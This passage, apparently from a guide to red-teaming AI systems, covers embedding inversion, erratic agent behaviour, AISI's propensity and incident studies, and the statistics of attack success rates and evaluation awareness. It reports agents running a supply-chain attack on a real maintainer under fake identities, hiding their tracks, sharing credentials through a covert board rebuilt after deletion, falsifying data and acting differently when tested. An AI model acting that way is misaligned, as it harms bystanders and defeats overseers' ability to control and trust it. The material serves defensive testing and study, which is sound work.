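Embeddings, the numbers that search software stores to find passages similar in meaning to a question, can reveal the original text. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues reconstructed text from embeddings, and in their most successful test they recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. A company that treats embeddings as less sensitive than the text because they are only numbers could therefore be making a mistake.

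Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted that attack to newer commercial systems. They trained models to turn embeddings back into text and tested them on passages of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 in each category. For one of OpenAI's embedding models, they recovered 47.4% of health-related requests and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. For a Mistral model, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%. The health-related requests, none of which came from medical records, may have been easier to recover because many used the same phrases. Longer passages may also be harder to recover exactly, but an attacker doesn't need every word to learn sensitive information. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports recovering such information from more than 80% of a sample of company emails, regardless of which embedding model had processed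 them.

The shop's tester can store sentences with made-up names and order numbers, try to obtain their embeddings with the access an outsider or ordinary employee would have, and count how many of those details an attack recovers. The attack must first work on unprotected embeddings, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the attack was weak. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe an experiment on clinical notes in which the attack recovered almost nothing even without a defence.

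The fix is to protect the embeddings with the same access controls as the original text and, where the search software allows it, to encrypt them. Deletion needs a separate check. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which embeddings marked as deleted stayed in the index, and an attacker could still turn them back into text until someone rebuilt the index. If a customer asks the shop to erase her data, deleting her chats may therefore not be enough.

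## Erratic behaviour when nobody is attacking

A coding assistant leaked live passwords when it couldn't find a settings file. This was erratic behaviour, meaning behaviour that varies or departs from instructions in a way the operator didn't intend, with no attacker involved. Such failures can do as much harm as an attack, and a red team that only imitates attackers may miss them.

### Four kinds of erratic behaviour

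Suppose the kitchen shop accepts returns for 30 days, and several customers type the same question about returning a toaster they bought 31 days ago. The assistant refuses most of the returns but agrees to a few. Its answers vary because of random sampling and the way servers batch requests.

A small change in wording can also change a model's answer. A customer who writes that she assumes she can still return her toaster may get a yes more often than one who asks whether she can. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a paper in April 2026 showing that phrasing affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

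Behaviour may also get worse over a long conversation. The 30-day rule is near the start of the context, and by the hundredth message it is a tiny part of it. When a conversation no longer fits in the context window, many systems replace the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction, and the model loses the rule if the summary leaves it out.

Finally, an agent may do things that nobody authorised. If the assistant can't find out why a parcel is late, it might email the courier and pose as the customer. An agent may do this consistently rather than at random, because it helps to finish the task.

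An injection or a backdoor could produce the same unwanted refund or email, so the tester has to look for the cause. The best starting point is a log of the complete context, including wiki pages, tool results and stored notes. If an outsider wrote any of it, the tester removes that text and repeats the request many times. If the failures stop, the text probably caused them, but if they continue at the same rate, something else did.

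A backdoor is harder to rule out. It usually causes frequent failures when the trigger is present and almost none otherwise, so the tester changes the request a few words at a time and records the failure rate. A rate that moves between 3% and 15% suggests ordinary sensitivity to wording. A jump from almost nothing to 90% when one phrase appears is a good reason to compare the model with its base model. Neither pattern is proof, because some backdoors respond to a whole subject and others work only some of the time. The tester can also try the same requests on models from other developers. If those models also fail in the same way, one company's poisoned data is an unlikely explanation.

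### How to test for it

To measure random variation, the tester asks the same question in, say, 100 fresh conversations, with the model version, settings and tools that customers get. The grader records the decision and ignores differences in wording. If the assistant accepts the late return in six of the 100, the estimated rate is 6%. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations would probably not show up in a test of this size.

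The tester then changes one thing and repeats the 100 runs. A rise from six acceptances to 18 with the confident wording is unlikely to be chance, but the tester learns very little from a rise to eight. Changing one thing at a time can also suggest why a model misbehaves. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* gives the example of a model that deletes messages recommending restrictions on AI. If a clearer instruction stops the deletions, the model may have misunderstood the original one. If the deletions increase when the model's goals conflict with those of its operators, misalignment is a more likely explanation.

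To test long sessions, the tester can ask about the toaster in the first message, after 30 messages of ordinary shopping talk, after 100, and after compaction, when a summary replaces earlier messages. If the answers get worse only after compaction, the tester checks whether the summary still contains the 30-day rule. The shop can fix a missing rule by adding it to every summary, but that won't help if the summary already includes the rule and the model doesn't follow it.

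Testers have to read an agent's transcript as well as its final answer, because the assistant might give the right delivery date after opening four other customers' orders to find it. The transcript records every action and, where the developer provides it, the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). UK AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

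Automated searches of transcripts can miss serious failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases but missed the set of transcripts containing the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This second search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

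### The April 2026 study of environmental factors

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) applied controlled changes on a much larger scale. The researchers, all at UK AISI at the time, collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 artificial environments. In one, an assistant chose which messages a chief executive should see and could suppress one that recommended discontinuing the AI. In another, a spam filter could misclassify a security alert about AI. The researchers called an action unsanctioned if the model took it on its own and it violated norms or people's intentions.

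They varied 12 factors independently and at random. They called six of them strategic because these should matter to a model that pursues a goal. These included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether the model faced replacement and whether anyone would review its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, instructions about acting independently, the amount of irrelevant text and the date.

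For each model and environment, the researchers fitted the equation

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂))),

where b sets the baseline and cᵢ is the effect of factor Fᵢ. Raising a c by ln 2, or about 0.69, doubles the odds of an unsanctioned action. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, so the method treats them as equal effects, even though the second is 17 times as large in percentage points.

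Giving the model a goal, or creating a conflict between its goals and people's, multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to 14%, or 50% to 60%. The effect varied somewhat between weaker and stronger models. When either factor had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, or to consult people when unsure, also had large effects. Whether the action would work made little difference, which is some evidence that the models weren't calculating consequences closely.

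The researchers compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each improved the equation's fit to the data. If S is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the other factors alone and T the improvement from all 12, the strategic share is (S − N + T) / 2T. For example, improvements of 60, 50 and 100 give a share of 55%. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30% and 70%, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The share depends on which factors the researchers chose, so the effects of single factors are more informative.

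Some effects differed by company. Adding irrelevant text increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's, had almost no effect on Google's and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. A team that tests one company's model in a short, tidy environment may therefore learn little about how another company's model will behave when its context is full of irrelevant text, such as old emails.

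The first versions of the environments produced almost no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. This can make comparisons misleading. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat, the rate of misbehaviour may fall simply because the adjustments suited the original version. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of factors and models. That makes the comparisons between factors more credible, but the overall rates still come from scenarios adjusted to produce misbehaviour. Some of the behaviour was also fairly innocent. In one environment, Claude models counted as failing when they asked the user for clarification instead of sending an urgent email.

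### The July 2026 incident

Three months later, UK AISI saw much more serious behaviour while testing something else. Its *Incident Report* describes an exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Over 122 runs, agents built on seven models had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag. On 28 July 2026, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they stopped every run and isolated the machines.

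The institute eventually counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort. It wrongly connected a public software project with its task and tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target is supposed to use. It researched the project's maintainers and used invented identities to press one of them to accept its code. It also sent people messages and files, some of them harmful, and planted instructions for other AI coding tools. When a member of the public warned that the code was malicious, the agent edited its earlier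 activity to look harmless and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Another agent left messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, which hosted the project, for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI says one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The runs were therefore not fully independent, so the ten bad ones can't count as ten separate decisions to break the rules.

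The conditions were very permissive. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet or that they must not deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it seem that the agents could complete the task only by going beyond its scope. But some agents took unsanctioned actions even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. No system monitored the runs for such actions as they happened. The institute has since set out to correct both this and the open internet access.

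### Why Mythos 5 kept going

Mythos 5 often described the people it targeted as characters in the test. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent treated the developers as part of the exercise even after reasoning that GitHub was probably real. That reasoning makes it harder to attribute the incident mainly to unclear instructions.

In October 2026, UK AISI published an investigation of the causes, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, while another program simulated the results of its actions, or asked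 it directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A tester who only asked the model whether the attack was acceptable would have learned almost nothing about what it would do.

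Of the seven models in this experiment, only Claude Opus 5.5 did not go on to attack. The others often attacked in situations where, if asked, they stated that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

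The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. It often pointed to a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid reasons than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and all its invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let it continue. As the task went on, it also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated despite having no new evidence, which is an example of decline over a long session.

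Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded the model too strongly for finishing tasks. They have good evidence for the pattern, because they changed the information the model had and observed what it did. Their explanation of its cause rests on indirect evidence, since UK AISI doesn't know in detail how Anthropic trained the model. The analysis also relies heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines their actions.

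### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, OpenAI researchers described how the agents had worked together.

According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the agents used OpenAI's internal package manager, a system for distributing software, as their message board. Over several weeks they shared login credentials, assignments and ways to exploit software flaws. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents set it up again in another way.

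An agent that acts on such a message is following text that did not come from its operator, as in a prompt injection. But here another agent on the same evaluation wrote the message, and no outside attacker was involved. A tester who read only one agent's transcript might conclude that someone had attacked it. To find the real cause, the tester would have to trace the message back to the agent that wrote it.

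### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether it would behave as Mythos 5 had. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). Most scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts at a cybersecurity challenge. Language models simulated every tool result, so the agent could not reach a real system. The cyber classifiers were off.

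GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 did not try in any run, but it faced fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit while the agent was still trying to set up a fake identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

The researchers then examined the ten scenarios that had most often led to unsanctioned behaviour in early tests. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of these runs. Each time, the software sent a standard message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. The model treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was automatic. Many agent systems send a similar message when no person is available, so the finding is relevant well beyond this test.

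In the same ten scenarios, the researchers added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on unclear instructions, but clarifying them did not eliminate it.

### Differences between models and companies

UK AISI's October investigation included a similar test of eight models, again with 100 simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, the main reason in its chain of thought when it didn't, and how often it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

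| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
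| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult, so it might do worse in an easier environment. Claude Opus 5.5 had a better reason for scoring zero, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement after Mythos 5 could therefore come from better alignment, better recognition of tests, or both.

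The rates ranged from 0% to 60% among Anthropic's models and from 0% to 32% among OpenAI's. OpenAI's rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's fell sharply after Mythos 5. A developer's name is therefore a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

Results also depend heavily on the test. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation by OpenAI in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. GPT-6 Astra did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's scenarios, and even in OpenAI's simulation it searched for login credentials more often.

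Tests of single agents may also miss behaviour that spreads between agents, such as the reuse of accounts in UK AISI's July test and the sharing of credentials on the OpenAI agents' message board. A company that plans to run agents in groups therefore needs to test them in groups and check what each agent leaves behind for the others.

### Do these failures predict what happens in ordinary use?

Some specialists think the incidents mostly reflect the way people set up the tests. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of AI going rogue can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Simon Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, was not surprised by the attacks on real targets, because the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. The sharp fall after one clear sentence about scope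 supports this view. GPT-6 Astra's frequent statements that its tool results were fabricated also support it, since a model may behave differently if it treats everything around it as fake. UK AISI thinks this may have caused some of the behaviour.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, sees the incidents as a warning about agents in general. He points out that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, all with strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Several of the conditions are also normal outside tests, where companies give agents internet access, hard tasks, summaries of earlier work and automatic messages telling them to continue. If newer models behave well partly because they recognise a test, the published rates could understate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

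The evidence supports Mitchell and Willison on how often such failures happen, and Hobbhahn on whether they can happen at all. Rates of 29% or 60% come from scenarios designed to tempt a model, with important safeguards turned off, so they are poor estimates of how often models fail in everyday work. OpenAI's simulation probably gives a better estimate, with about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a company that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a day would still get about six serious flags a day. Mythos 5 also kept attacking after the researchers had removed most of the doubt about whether its target was real, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

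The kitchen shop's assistant has a much easier job than breaking into a network, but its testers can recreate the conditions that caused trouble. They can ask it to find an order that the lookup tool can't return, reply to its questions only with an automatic message to continue, and read every action it takes. If it emails the courier under a customer's name, the shop should tell it plainly not to. In UK AISI's test, there were still 4 attacks in 49 runs with a clear one-sentence instruction, so the shop should also block the email tool from sending such messages.

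## What a test result can and cannot show

Suppose the shop's testers ask the assistant once to find an order that the lookup tool can't return, and it passes by apologising to the customer instead of writing to the courier. They have learned very little, because an assistant that misbehaves in half of all runs would still pass a single run half the time. They would learn more from a single failure, which would prove that the assistant can fail this way, but not whether to expect it daily or once in ten years.

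### How many clean runs are enough

If every run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table applies this formula to four failure rates and adds the number of failures to expect in a million uses.

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure in 100 runs | In 300 runs | Expected failures in a million uses |
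|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 100 |

The same formula gives the highest failure rate still plausible after a clean test. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper limit is about 1%, so a system with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs.

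Microsoft's backdoor scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 23% for its false-alarm rate, and the exact calculation, which is better for so few models, gives 21%. A company that scanned 1,000 clean models could get anywhere from no false alarms to about 210.

When a test does produce failures, a common formula for the 95% interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n),

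where r is the observed rate. In July 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of UK AISI's 122 runs, or 8%. The formula gives an interval of 3% to 13%, and an exact method gives 4% to 15%.

But that 8% pools seven models. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs, with an exact interval of 10% to 36%, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3%, and the other five models never did. If UK AISI had given Mythos 5 more of the runs, the overall figure would probably have been higher without any model behaving worse. The other five models might still take such actions, because they had only 44 runs between them. If they shared those equally, each had about nine, and nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%. These limits are calculated as if the runs were independent, which they were not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

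Repeating one question is also no substitute for asking many. If an assistant always fails on one question in every 100 and never fails on the rest, a tester who picks one question at random and asks it 300 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. Asking 300 randomly chosen questions once each raises the chance of seeing a failure from 1% to 95%.

UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but testers need to set the stopping rule in advance. If they stop whenever the results happen to look good, they will make the system look safer than it is.

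### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

A published attack success rate depends as much on how the testers attacked the model as on the model itself. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens many published comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, both against a Llama 2 chat model. They generated 392 replies to each request with their own method and kept the one that looked most harmful, while the rival method got one reply. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

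Chouldechova and colleagues then measured the effect of repetition alone. They took 160 requests from another study, sent them to Llama 2 7B Chat without a jailbreak, and drew 50 replies to each at a high temperature. The grader counted at least one reply as harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original study, most of the 17 jailbreak methods scored below 60% on this model with about 50 tries each. The two studies used different graders and the model dates from 2023, so the exact gap means little. Still, anyone who reports the best of 50 tries should show that the method beats asking 50 times without a jailbreak.

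A success rate over several attempts is hard to convert into a rate per attempt. On a set of 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan's competitions, OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% would mean about 0.6% per attempt. If the attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the rate per attempt would also be 8.5%. A reader needs the results for each scenario to tell these cases apart.

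A test result also depends on the choice of prompts. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, yet one asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions. A model that answers the harmless questions wrongly looks unsafe. Prompts can also favour a newer model. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attackers instructed to break its earlier models, so it expected those models to score worse on this set.

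Two tests of the same model may measure different things. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the public product. It also warns that scores from its older system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. UK AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks have produced three figures for GPT-6 Astra: 12% in OpenAI's system card, 29% in the institute's own report later that month and 32% in October. The set-up or the definition of an attack probably changed between reports. The 12% fell to 0.4%, or 2 runs in 500, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

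### When the grader is wrong

Most large tests use a language model to decide whether each attack succeeded. Suppose the grader catches a share t of the harmful replies and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones. If the true success rate is a, the measured rate will on average be

m = ta + f(1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can appear different. Both systems produce harmful replies 50% of the time, and the grader judges about 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the grader catches 76% of one system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the other. A tester who knows the share of harmful replies caught (t) and the share of harmless replies wrongly flagged (f) can recover the true rate from the measured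 rate (m) as (m − f)/(t − f), but has to estimate t and f separately for each model and each kind of attack.

Automated graders can do very badly on the replies that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the graders did only slightly better than chance. Having them vote would not have fixed this, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

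Human reviewers labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, the easiest replies to judge, so the graders would do better on a complete set. But the flagged replies determine an attack's success rate. One attack in the study tried up to 10,000 variations of each request. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would produce about ten false successes in 10,000 tries, even if the model never complied. On the smallest model, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for wrong flags and the lowest afterwards.

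Other graders make the opposite mistake and miss harmful replies. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested graders on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier built for the job found 97% of the harmful ones, though about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general-purpose language models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, so the same attack could look weak or strong depending on which one graded it.

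Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight language models grade the same 900 replies with the same instructions. The measured attack success rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B reported no successes, while the reference grader reported 128. The two still agreed on 78% of the replies, because most were plain refusals. Many of the attacks had asked for harmful material in the form of a story or a historical account, and small graders tended to label answers in that form as evasive. Without the three small graders, the highest rate on each set was at most 2.8 times the lowest.

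Bin Safi doesn't treat any grader's labels as ground truth, so the study measures how much the graders disagree, not how accurate they are. A quick check would still have exposed the problem. Llama 3.1 8B had labelled about 180 replies as evasive and none as compliant, which should prompt someone to read a few of the 180.

Graders err in both directions, so readers can't correct a published rate by assuming it is too high. The testers have to label a random sample of replies by hand, including some that the grader passed. If the grader passes 1,000 replies and a person reads 100 of them without finding a harmful one, there could still be up to about 30 harmful replies among the 1,000, by the rule of three.

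### Many successes, few methods

A team that reports 200 successful attacks may have found anywhere from one flaw to 200. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's July test came from one agent's long effort, and PISmith's thousands of injections may have been rewordings of a few attacks. A practical way to count is to treat all the successes that one repair would stop as one finding.

Once the team has grouped its successes by method, it can estimate how much it has missed. The chance that its next success will use a new method is roughly the number of methods seen exactly once, divided by the total number of successes. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. If 200 successes fall into 12 methods, four of which appeared only once, the chance is about 2%. The team has then found most of what its way of searching is likely to find, but another team that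 searches differently might quickly discover a new method.

### Attackers who search for the worst case

The sampling formulas suit failures that occur at random, as they do when ordinary customers ask questions. But an attacker looks for an input that works and then reuses it. Suppose one wording in a million always gets the shop's assistant to reveal another customer's address. A tester who tries 30,000 random wordings will probably find nothing, and can correctly report an upper limit of one in 10,000 for random wordings. An attacker who keeps adjusting the wordings that got the most promising replies may find one that works much sooner, and will then succeed every time they use it.

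OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers already know any input that worked in the test. If attackers can send input directly, an attack is likely, even if the successful input was a small share of the test set. A rare failure with severe consequences still deserves attention. OWASP also warns that a model that resists attacks in single messages may fail over a long conversation, so testers need to try both.

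OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra with fixed prompts and with adaptive attackers, which read each answer and change their approach over several turns. It reports the adaptive results by how many attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a much harder standard than an average. In OpenAI's own automated test of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. At a 0.21% failure rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

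Gray Swan's injections worked on GPT-6 Astra in at least 0.6% of attempts, about three times as often as those in OpenAI's own test. A likely reason is that OpenAI had trained the model against its own automated attacker. Gray Swan used a fixed set of attacks, so new ones written specifically for this model could succeed more often.

A red team can still report an adaptive test meaningfully by stating how many attackers there were, what they knew, which tools they had and how long they tried. It can also treat attackers rather than attempts as the sample. If 20 teams chosen at random from the same pool all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another team from that pool would succeed is 14%. That limit doesn't apply to a better-funded team, or to the same teams after somebody has published a new technique.

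### Models that recognise a test

More runs can't remove every doubt about a result. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With so many runs, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's rate is only about 0.1% to 0.3%. But in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. Apollo also had only three days for testing.

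A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that it may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that its actions in a simulation won't have consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers changed the rate of covert actions by adding thoughts about being tested to models' reasoning or removing them. This is good evidence that recognising a test can cause changes in behaviour. In another experiment it cites, the size and direction of the effect varied between models, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

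Explicit mentions of being tested seem increasingly common in model outputs. Anthropic reports significantly more of them for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models, although a rise could also mean that a model states its suspicions more readily. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because such mentions were too frequent for its tests to be reliable.

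A model may represent a test internally without mentioning it, and counting mentions would miss this. Training on information about evaluations may also make models behave more safely in tests without any comment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

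Basing tests on real work makes them harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks by having its new model, GPT-6 Astra, continue employees' past sessions with simulated tools. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, which several models had produced.

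OpenAI then excluded every task on which either model had shown such awareness. On the remaining tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% for all tasks. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's better result, though unexpressed awareness might.

The kitchen shop can do something similar by replaying old support chats with realistic names and order numbers, then comparing the failure rate with the rate in new customer chats. If the assistant grants late refunds in 1% of the replayed chats and 4% of the new ones, the replayed chats may lack some questions that customers now ask, or the model may have recognised the test. Running the questions that led to late refunds in the new chats through the test system many times each would help show which explanation is right.

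## Planning, containing and reporting a test, and what the law requires

A 4% failure rate means little to readers who don't know what the team was trying to do, what access it had and what it didn't test. The team and its client settle most of this before anyone attacks the system. OWASP divides an engagement into eight steps. The team agrees on objectives, studies the system, identifies threats, writes attack scenarios, runs them and assesses the risks. The system's owner then fixes the problems, and the team tests again.

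### From an objective to an attack scenario

The kitchen shop could ask its testers to find out whether an outsider can obtain a customer's address. That is more useful than asking them to "test the assistant", because everyone will know when an attack has succeeded and why it matters. The shop must also decide which failures it will accept. It may not mind if a customer gets the assistant to write a rude poem, so the testers can leave such attacks out. OWASP recommends keeping them on file, because circumstances change. For example, rude poems would matter if the shop later began publishing the assistant's replies on its website.

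The testers then need written permission that names the systems, accounts and dates covered and a person who can stop the test. Attacking a computer without permission can be a crime, for example under the UK's Computer Misuse Act or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The shop can authorise attacks on its own assistant, but not on the company that rents servers to it or on the manufacturers who edit its wiki.

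The next step is the threat model, and Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the form that Microsoft's AI red team uses. It lists the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that makes an attack possible and the impact. In the coffee-machine attack, the actor is someone with a manufacturer's account and the method is indirect prompt injection. The weakness is an email tool that accepts any address, and the impact is that a stranger learns where a customer lives. The actor can also be an ordinary customer who means no harm.

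Microsoft's team starts with the possible impact and works backwards to the attacks that could cause it, using what it knows about the model to drop unpromising ones. For instance, a small model may not understand text in an unusual encoding, so there is little point in hiding instructions in such text. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, which can also make them easier to jailbreak. The setting matters as much as the model, since the same model can do far more harm summarising patient records than helping someone write a story.

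A scenario turns a threat into a test by specifying a starting point, a goal and a way to detect success. OWASP gives the example of getting a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price. The severity depends partly on whether the quote would bind the dealer, so the testers may need to ask a lawyer before grading it. When an attack is supposed to trigger an action, OWASP advises looking for the action itself. For example, the shop's testers should check whether a made-up address arrived in the attacker's mailbox, because the assistant's reply in the chat may not mention the email.

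### What each level of access allows

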